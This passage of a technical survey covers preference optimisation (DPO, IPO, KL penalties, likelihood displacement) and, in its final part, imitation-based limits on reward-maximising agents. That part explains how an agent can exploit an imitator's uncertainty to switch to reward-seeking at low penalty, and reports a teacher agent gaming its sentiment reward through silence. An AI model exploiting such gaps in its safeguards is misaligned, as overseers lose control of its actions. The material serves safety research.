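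On three data sets, the max-min chatbot's answers beat the starting model's by the minority's standard in 60%, 56% and 56% of comparisons. For a chatbot trained with a single reward model, the figures were 45%, 46% and 45% when the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one in the reward model's training data. However, Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the max-min chatbot on equal groups, and with equal groups the single reward model's chatbot reached 52%, 54% and 53%. With 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points.

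However much data the developer collects, comparisons determine only the gaps between a group's scores. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves the likelihood unchanged, but could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off under this objective. The developer therefore has to decide how to compare one group's scores with another's.

### How well personalised models predict small groups

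Another approach gives the reward model information about the user, such as an identifier or their past choices. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested several such models in *PAFO*, using two data sets with groups of unequal size. In PersonalLLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among other users. In DSP, the minority was three types of user, each making up 5% of the population. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

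| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on minorities | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| Further training on minorities only | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |

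For users in the minority, VPL and GPO, which infer a description of the user, did little better than a single score for everyone, and sometimes much worse. P-RLHF, which learns a vector for each user, did far better. So giving a model information about the user doesn't ensure that it learns what unusual users want. Log loss is still summed over all the comparisons, most of which come from the majority.

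PAFO trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's predictions for that specialist's group. It needs group labels only during training. For minorities, it scored less than two points higher than simply giving them more weight. The PersonalLLM results are also weak evidence about real people, because that benchmark simulates its users by combining existing reward models, as *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes.

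*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models of individual annotators, which tended to predict people better if those people agreed with other annotators. The amount of data from each person did not correlate significantly with accuracy. If that holds more widely, asking someone with rare views for more comparisons may help less than finding others who share those views. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which pairs an answer that follows a user's criteria with one that violates them, the best reward model was right 75.94% of the time.

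A developer can also represent disagreement without identifying the annotators. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward functions in which the share that favours an answer matches the share of annotators who do. A number of functions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to keep the calibration error below $\varepsilon$. Five functions would reproduce the three-option example exactly if three had the larger group's ranking and two had the smaller group's. The set keeps the information that a single score loses, but the developer of a chatbot that always gives one answer still has to choose between the groups. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes this objection to diversity-aware methods that end with a single target.

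### The case for a single score

Pooling everyone's comparisons makes the estimates more precise. Suppose 1,000 raters compare the same two answers, 50 of them belong to a small group, and about 80% of raters both inside and outside the group prefer the same answer. The estimated gap between the answers' scores has a standard error of 0.08 when it is based on all the raters and 0.35 when it is based on the group alone. The pooled estimate will usually be closer to the group's true gap than an estimate from the group alone, unless the group's true gap differs from everyone else's by more than about 0.35. Real data can be just as limited. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tested personalised reward models with only 50 comparisons for each new user on one data set. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reduces the amount of data needed from each person by describing their reward as a weighted mixture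 of a few shared functions, so the model only has to learn a few weights per person.

Using a single score for everyone can also limit flattery. Suppose 30% of raters believe a false rumour and prefer answers that confirm it, while the rest prefer a correction. A single score would rate the correction 0.85 higher, but personal scores would reward the chatbot for confirming the rumour to those who believe it. The single score only helps here if the majority is right. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight personalisation methods on three data sets and found that personalisation could reduce models' safety alignment by up to 20%.

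According to *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), it may be reasonable to assume that people share preferences about factuality and safety. A developer could then use one score for these and personal scores for matters such as length and tone. But people also disagree about what is harmful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied social media posts whose annotators often disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Each post had three annotators, so a 2–1 split could mean that they defined hateful content differently or that one had misread the post. A developer would need more judgements per post to find out whether annotators share a standard.

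## Direct preference optimization and the falling probability of preferred answers

A chatbot trained only to maximise a reward model's scores learns to give whichever answer scores highest, even if that score is wrong. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning.

### Reward maximisation with a KL penalty

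Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a reverse KL, because it averages over the policy's own answers. The best policy has a simple form:

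$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. We can check the formula by solving it for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference policy writes answers A and B equally often and 90% of raters prefer A, which gives a reward gap of 2.2. With $\beta=1$, the best policy writes A 90% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds in favour of A are about 3.5 billion to one. In this example, the penalty preserves the minority's 10% share only when $\beta=1$.

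### Deriving DPO

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid it by working backwards from the policy to the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the gap between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, define

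$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

The predicted probability that a rater prefers the winner is then $\sigma(\beta h)$, and the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h).$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with $\beta h$ in place of the score gap, so DPO is maximum likelihood on the raters' choices. A developer can run it on a fixed set of comparisons without generating text during training.

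Each update raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser with the same weight, $\beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta h))$. Apart from the factor $\beta$, this is the weight a label has in a reward model's gradient, so it shrinks as the model assigns the label a higher probability. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the language model could degenerate.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimum whenever the Bradley–Terry fit has a finite solution, even if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The Borda count ranking described in the previous section therefore also applies to DPO.

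### Answers that win every comparison

If one of two answers wins every comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit has no finite solution. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO's optimum then has an infinite $h$ and gives the losing answer a probability of zero. Increasing $\beta$ doesn't change this optimum, because $\beta h$ is infinite there for any positive $\beta$. The penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference therefore has no effect here.

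The value of $\beta$ affects the policy if training stops early. Suppose the reference policy writes both answers equally often, and training ends when the model predicts that 99% of raters prefer the winner. The policy then writes the winner 99% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, but only 61% of the time if $\beta$ is 10.

Unanimous labels are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time. With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the right policy would still produce the second answer 20% of the time, but DPO trained on the three unanimous labels drives that probability to zero.

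An explicit reward model usually avoids this problem, somewhat by accident, because regularisation keeps its score gaps smaller than an exact fit to the data would require. The second stage therefore applies the KL penalty to finite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a policy on three answers, a, b and c, with one comparison per pair. Answer a beat both of the others, and b beat c. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on a at every penalty strength they tried. If an answer has lost at least once and never won, its probability goes to zero. They expect this case to be more common in practice, because most possible answers appear in the data rarely or never.

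### IPO's finite target

The two-stage method and DPO both reward an answer by the log-odds that people prefer it. On this scale, raising a preference from 99% to 99.6% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, and certainty is worth infinitely much. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose using the preference probability itself, which can never exceed 1. They call the method identity preference optimization (IPO). Its loss on a comparison is

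$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the penalty strength and corresponds to DPO's $\beta$. The winner's advantage over the reference now has a finite target, which shrinks as the penalty grows. The table gives how often the best policy writes the winner if the reference policy writes both answers equally often.

| Penalty strength | DPO, 90% prefer the winner | DPO, all prefer it | IPO, 90% prefer it | IPO, all prefer it |
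|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 100% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 60% | 62% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 100% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

An increase in agreement among raters from 90% to 100% hardly changes IPO's target, but in DPO it overrides the KL penalty. IPO keeps the effect of a small sample finite, but it doesn't adjust for the sample's size. Its target depends only on the share of raters who chose the winner, so a single comparison produces the same target as a hundred unanimous ones.

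A finite target can also be too low to put the answers in the right order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target adds a constant margin to the reference policy's log-ratio between the winner and the loser. Suppose the reference gives the loser a hundred times the winner's probability. With $\tau=0.5$, a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the loser 37 times the winner's probability. With $\tau=0.1$, it gives the winner 1.5 times the loser's probability.

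The evidence for IPO in the original paper comes from toy problems. In one of them, the fourth of four answers beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to both the third and the fourth 75% of the time. At a penalty strength of 0.1, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that IPO favoured the fourth answer and DPO the first, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference. Yet if all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, or average win rate against the others, which is 0.75 for the fourth answer and 0.50 for the first. A fully trained DPO policy should have favoured the fourth as well, so the difference probably came from sampling or incomplete training.

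### Why a preferred answer can become less likely

Both losses depend on the two answers only through the difference $h$. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes both IPO and DPO for controlling the ratio of the two answers' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference. Suppose the winner's probability falls from 30% to 3% and the loser's from 10% to 0.01%. The ratio rises from 3 to 300, so the loss falls, but the model now gives some other answer 97% of the time.

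The loss allows the preferred answer's probability to fall but does not require it. If each answer had its own independent logit, every update would raise the preferred answer's logit and lower the rejected answer's by the same amount, so the preferred answer's probability would always rise. That probability can fall only because a language model computes all its logits from shared parameters.

The model computes a token's logit by multiplying a vector for the token by a vector for the text so far. Suppose these vectors have a single component, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, and a constant for each token sets its starting probability. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". This difference is $-1-(-2)=1$, which is the direction of "Yes". The table shows the effect of moving the text's vector by 2.

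| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +2 | 10% | 86% |
| No | −2 | 85% | 13% |
| Never | −4 | 5% | 0.1% |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss demands, and the model now says "Yes".

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answers' log probability during successful training. They prove that, for one-token answers, the fall is larger when the vectors of the preferred and dispreferred answers point in similar directions, and when the vectors of other probable tokens point in the direction of the preferred answer's vector minus the dispreferred answer's. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers, large data sets or the initial round of supervised fine-tuning. To test whether any of these is necessary,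 Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed.

| Model | Preferred over | Preferred token's probability | Opposed or doubtful tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |
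| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Each figure is the largest drop at any point in training, averaged over ten runs, so it may overstate how far the probability had fallen by the end. In the third row, most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. The drops also occurred without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO, so IPO's finite target does not prevent them.

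### Safety training that reduced refusals

Displacement can do damage when both answers in a pair are good. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chatbots that already refused most unsafe requests refuse more of them. For each request, the chatbot wrote two answers, and a judge model marked which were refusals. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO was mostly training the chatbot to prefer one refusal to another.

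Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training requests before training and 33.4% after, while Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The results on test requests were similar. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from their theory. Let $\mathbf h^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, and $\mathbf h^-$ the same sum for the other answer. The score, which they call CHES, is

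$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle \mathbf h^+,\mathbf h^-\rangle-\|\mathbf h^+\|^2 .$$

They then trained models on sets of 512 ordinary chatbot comparisons that differed in their CHES scores. Preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the sets with the lowest. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement. However, CHES partly measures length. The inner products between the model's vectors are nearly always positive, so pairs with a long losing answer get high scores.

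For the refusal data, the researchers corrected the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more. This filtering discards most of the data, including every judgement about which of two similar refusals is better worded.

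A second remedy adds the log loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, which directly pushes up that answer's probability. This also prevented the drop in refusals, though the refusal rate rose less than with filtering. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred answer's probability falls below its level under the reference policy. Both methods bring back part of supervised fine-tuning, including the pressure to reproduce whatever the preferred answer contains.

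### When the preferred answer should lose probability

A fall in the preferred answer's probability is not always a fault. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved how well models follow general instructions, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there. The formula for $\pi^*$ also gives a reason to expect some displacement. Suppose the reference policy writes three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, their rewards are 1, 0 and 3, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy, $\pi^*$, writes them 24%, 5% and 71% of the time. If raters compare only the first two, they correctly prefer the first, yet its probability should fall by about half because the third answer is better.

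Developers often collect comparisons by sampling two answers from the model, so the preferred answer may only be the less bad of the two. Raising its probability would then limit how much the model can improve. But a comparison between two answers contains no information about a third, and the probability these two lose may go to a better answer or to a harmful one, depending on how the model generalises. A developer can find out which only by checking what the model writes after training.

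### Which KL divergence DPO minimises

Authors disagree about whether DPO minimises forward or reverse KL, mainly because they compare different distributions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares the recorded preference labels with the model's predictions of them. Under that comparison, DPO and reward modelling both minimise forward KL, as any use of maximum likelihood does. The reinforcement learning stage after reward modelling minimises reverse KL from the policy to $\pi^*$.

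A label has only two outcomes, so forward KL on labels does not make a policy cover all the good answers. It heavily penalises a model for treating a rater's recorded choice as almost impossible, but sets no lower limit on the probability of writing either answer. In the example with "Yes", "No" and "Never", with $\beta=1$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers "No" to "Never" rises from 50% to 88%, while the probability of writing "No" falls from 85% to 13%.

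The paper on DMPO, a preference method for image-generating diffusion models, treats DPO as minimising forward KL from a target policy $\pi^*$ to the trained model, whereas DMPO minimises reverse KL. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar and colleagues look at how probabilities move during training. They argue that lowering the probability of losing answers makes a method mode-seeking, because probability can shift quickly towards a few answers. Neither paper contradicts Swamy and colleagues, since a loss can be forward KL on labels and still concentrate the policy's probability on a few answers.

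However, pushing answers down does not always have that effect. The SPIN method treats human answers as winners and the model's own samples as losers. Swamy and colleagues show that if SPIN's loss is linear, the push on the losers averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. The average update is then the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

(The terminology adds to the confusion. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, call the usual penalty, from the policy to the starting model, "forward" KL, while most other authors call it reverse.)

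Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two-stage method and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, both optimisations are exact, and the model can represent the best policies. In practice, two-stage training usually does better, which is surprising because passing the data through a reward model can only lose information. After experiments on summarising, Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules.

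### Loss of diversity under both directions of the penalty

The usual explanation for why chatbots become repetitive is the direction of the KL penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reverse KL is mode-seeking, while minimising forward KL would require samples from the target distribution, which nobody can draw. An obvious response is to reverse the penalty so that it averages over answers from the reference policy, which are easy to sample.

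GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that changing the direction of the KL penalty need not help. In their analysis, the target distribution itself depends on the penalty and its strength, the reward and the reference policy. If the penalty is weak, or several correct answers earn equal rewards, the target tends to concentrate on one group of answers under either direction.

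The formulas for the two optima make this concrete. Under the reverse-KL penalty, the best policy is $\pi^*$. With forward KL, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem in the usual way 20% of the time and in an unusual way 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. The usual solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

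| Reward for the unusual solution | $\beta$ | Penalty | Usual | Unusual | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Reverse KL | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.1 | Forward KL | 87.9% | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | Reverse KL | over 99.99% | 0.0002% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | Forward KL | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

With equal rewards, both penalties keep the reference policy's ratio of 20 to 1, so the unusual solution stays rare. With unequal rewards and a weak penalty, both nearly eliminate it. Forward KL leaves it about 400 times as much probability as the other penalty does, but that is still one answer in a thousand. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* shows more generally that, under the forward-KL penalty, the answers below the top one together receive at most $\beta(1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{top}))/\Delta$ of the probability, where $\Delta$ is the smallest reward gap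 between them and the top answer.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the reverse-KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero if the reference policy does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But the theorem still allows an answer's probability to fall to 0.0002%, at which point a user would almost never see it.

Some experiments do favour forward KL. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a model trained with a reverse-KL penalty used a single style of solution, while one trained with a forward-KL penalty used several. Forward KL also improved first-attempt accuracy and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. A possible explanation comes from *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generation, which observes that a reverse-KL penalty acts only on samples the policy generates. Once the policy stops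 producing a rare solution, training gets no signal to restore it. A forward-KL penalty averages over the reference policy's answers, which still include that solution. Forward KL may therefore slow the loss of diversity during training, even where its optimum is nearly as concentrated as reverse KL's.

Changing the reward addresses the cause more directly. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, rescales rewards so that the target distribution gives substantial probability to all the high-reward answers. They report more diversity and better performance with either direction of KL, both in language models and in models that generate molecules. In the first row of the table, adding 0.3 to the reward for the unusual solution would make the two correct solutions equally common.

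*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the reward objective, and describes the KL penalty as only counteracting it. The paper's remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If the divisor is treated as a constant during each update, the gradient is that of $\sum_o r(o)\log p(o)$, where $r(o)$ and $p(o)$ are the reward and probability of outcome $o$. This is log loss weighted by reward. Critics of supervised fine-tuning wanted to remove the $1/p$ factor, but here it keeps the policy from losing rare outcomes.

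### Clipping extreme probability ratios

Online training, in which the model generates the answers it learns from, generally does better than DPO on a fixed data set but takes far more computation. Liu and colleagues propose an explanation from prospect theory, which describes how people judge risky choices. People overweight extreme outcomes, so a 20% chance of winning \$100 might feel like 30%. If people perceive a chatbot's possible answers in a similar way, training should sample answers in proportion to their perceived probability. By this account, online samples match that distribution more closely than a fixed data set does, and the clipping in common reinforcement learning methods happens to imitate this distortion in perceived probability.

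The Humanline method makes two changes to a loss such as DPO's. Every $k$ steps, it replaces the reference policy with the policy from the previous step. It also limits the ratio of each token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. In most experiments, the allowed range is 0.22 to 4.48. A token whose ratio is outside the range doesn't affect the update. For example, a token whose probability has risen from 1% to 5% since the last replacement has a ratio of 5, so it doesn't affect updates until the next replacement.

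Humanline limits how far a token's probability can move between replacements, regardless of how improbable the token is. This differs from dropping records with a high log loss. For example, Humanline keeps a token to which both policies give one chance in a million, because the ratio is 1.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a fixed set of comparisons. Online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of ordinary offline training, and the Humanline versions of DPO and two other methods matched online training. For GRPO, Humanline on fixed data was over six times as fast as online training, though about half as fast as ordinary offline training. Replacing the reference accounted for most of the gain, but matching online training also required clipping.

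Improbable answers were still a problem. Liu and colleagues divided the data by the average log probability per token under the initial model. Training on the lowest quarter gave clearly worse results, which they attribute to more frequent clipping. The method may therefore be of little use for teaching a model answers that it initially gives low probability.

Replacing the reference also means that training no longer keeps the model close to the original. In DPO, a comparison's gradient shrinks as $h$ grows, but each replacement returns $h$ to nearly zero, so training on a unanimous pair can keep pushing the two answers' probabilities apart. This may be one reason frequent replacement made training less stable. On mathematics problems, replacing the reference at every step caused rewards to collapse, while intervals of 12 to 24 steps worked. With a suitable interval, a small Qwen model that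 generated new solutions 64 times less often reached the same accuracy as online training, about 59%.

The experiments support the two changes more than the psychological theory behind them. Liu and colleagues assumed that the distortion in how people perceive probabilities has the same shape for text as for money, but did not measure it. Limiting how far a policy moves between updates could stabilise training even if people don't perceive probabilities that way.

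## Imitation models used to restrain a reward-maximising agent

The KL penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its reference policy can also guard against strategies that earn a high reward but that the designers would never accept. One proposal uses an imitator as the reference policy, which is a model trained to predict what a trusted person would do. The agent may seek reward only while its behaviour stays close to these predictions. It could then do better than the person without doing anything the person would never do.

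If the agent is certain to take an act to which the imitator gives probability $q$, the KL divergence from the agent to the imitator is $-\ln q$. This is 0.7 nats for an act the person takes half the time, 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million act and infinite for an act to which the imitator gives zero probability. Total variation distance, which is less sensitive to slips in training data, is a poor safeguard here. With a limit of 0.1, the agent could take an act the person would never take 10% of the time. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that under such a limit the agent raises the probability only of acts that maximise expected reward, even if the imitator is perfect. KL is attractive for this purpose because it heavily penalises acts that have tiny probabilities under the imitator, although the same property causes trouble when the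 data contain slips.

### The probability an imitator leaves for unseen acts

Suppose someone has faced the same kind of decision 1,000 times and always acted in the ordinary way. A Bayesian imitator that starts by treating every frequency as equally likely follows Laplace's rule of succession and gives the alternative act a probability of $1/(1000+2)$. An agent that is certain to take this act has a KL divergence from the imitator of $\ln 1002$, or about 6.9 nats. If the person would never take it, the agent's KL divergence from the person is infinite.

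This imitator is excellent by the standard of log loss, with a forward KL from the person to the imitator of only 0.001 nats. But KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, as Cohen and colleagues point out, so an agent can be close to an imitator that is close to the person and still be infinitely far from the person. Training on log loss makes the divergence from the person to the imitator small, but the proposal's safety depends on the divergence from the agent to the person.

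More data helps slowly, because each tenfold increase in ordinary observations adds 2.3 nats to the penalty for the unseen act. A million observations bring the penalty to 13.8 nats.

With a KL penalty instead of a limit, the best policy is again the reference distribution, here the imitator's, reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this reweighting as updating a prior. If the unseen act earns a reward of 1, the ordinary act earns 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the agent takes the unseen act 96% of the time. If the person's true probability of taking that act is one in a billion, an agent penalised using that probability would take it only 0.002% of the time.

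### Why new situations make the penalty weak

Under Laplace's rule, an agent incurs a further penalty each time it repeats the unseen act, and ten such acts in a row add up to 54 nats. A more flexible imitator also allows for people changing. Suppose it assigns 99.9% probability to the person carrying on as before and 0.1% to the person switching permanently to the unseen act. The agent then incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats the first time it takes that act and none afterwards, because the imitator is conditioned on the agent's past acts as if they were the person's, and only the switch can explain them.

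Cohen and colleagues build their argument on this possibility. They start from the premise that, in new situations, a careful Bayesian imitator must give some probability to many acts that the person would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out.

They add that a reward-maximising agent can exploit this probability. Someone who samples from the imitator will rarely see the improbable act, but an agent searching for the highest reward can choose it every time.

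The next premise is that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. An instruction to maximise a number, for example, is much shorter than a description of a particular person's habits. The imitator should require more evidence to rule out simple behaviour than complex behaviour, because Occam's razor gives simple hypotheses more weight.

To make this precise, Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computer program as a hypothesis and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Take any program that predicts the person well. A slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event $E$ occurs, and from then on predicts the acts that earn the most reward. If the addition takes $\Delta$ bits, the longer program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.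 No data recorded before $E$ can lower that ratio, since the two programs have made identical predictions. When $E$ occurs, an agent can therefore switch to seeking reward at a total cost of at most $\Delta$ bits, where

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d .$$

$K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $x$, $U$ is the reward function, and $d$ is a constant for the code that runs the search. The remaining term accounts for a number the search needs as input, the product of the target reward $v$ and the imitator's probability $\xi$ for the history so far.

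Neither the length of the agent's life nor the amount of training data appears in this bound. More data matters only because more simple events will already have occurred, so $E$ has to be more complicated to be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the start of a new calendar year is always unprecedented and easy to describe.

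This matters because earning nearly maximal reward can be harmful. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents capable enough to take control of the process that determines their reward, and the highest-scoring strategies for such agents could be disastrous.

### The silent teacher

To test parts of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a sentiment classifier. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

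The agents learned to say nothing, because silence from the teacher tended to produce silence from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, and empty messages left room for more replies. The agents used most of their divergence budget on the first few silences. After that, the silences already in the transcript made further silence probable under the imitation model, so continuing added little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agents were silent at least as large a share of the time, although the budget per token was smaller. Developers should therefore monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token. A limit of 0.01 nats per token, for instance, allows 10,000 nats over a million tokens.

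A budget of 10 nats lets an agent do for certain what the imitator would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student's remarks with silence, and conclude that the agent's behaviour was further from people's than from Mixtral's. This is plausible, but they had no human distribution to measure against. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test their premise about reward-seeking policies, because silence is simple whether or not it earns reward.

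*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar failures in a more ordinary setting. A language model trained to score highly with a weaker judge model exploited that judge's errors to a similar extent at all four KL-penalty weights tested, from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalties were inadequate, but this may be because they were too weak, regardless of how uncertain the imitator was.

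### What a critic can deny

Solomonoff induction can't run on any computer, which Cohen and colleagues accept is the main limitation of their negative result. They reply that it formalises extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that become more careful. A critic can answer that the short program in the proof has to perform an enormous search. A network of limited size can't do this, so it may give almost no probability to the particular steps of a brilliant plan, and the agent would incur a larger penalty for each step. Silence requires no such search, so the experiment is better evidence about crude strategies than about ingenious ones.

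The size of the budget is also open to dispute, because a program that describes a reward function, an event and a search is probably longer than 20 nats (about 29 bits). A tight limit could therefore work without contradicting the theorem, but it would have to cover the agent's whole life, and the agent could then do only slightly better than the person.

Another approach is to make the reward model itself cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores to answers it can't assess reliably, and reports good performance without any KL penalty, even when the policy moved far from its starting point. If such scores stayed reliable under a much stronger search, a high reward would no longer be a reason for suspicion.

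### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL limit and replace the imitator. They recommend the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which keeps a set of plausible models of the person. A model belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the more probable models. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

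Suppose three models give act B probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 10%, and give A the rest. The imitator takes B 0.1% of the time and A 90% of the time, and asks the person the other 9.9%. In the earlier example of a possible permanent switch, an $\alpha$ of 0.0001 keeps both hypotheses in the set. No act has positive probability under both, so the imitator always asks, and one ordinary answer rules out the switch.

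As long as the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an act a higher probability than the person does. An agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so any policy within the divergence budget for the imitator is also within that budget for the person. A true model with prior weight $w$ stays in the set throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$.

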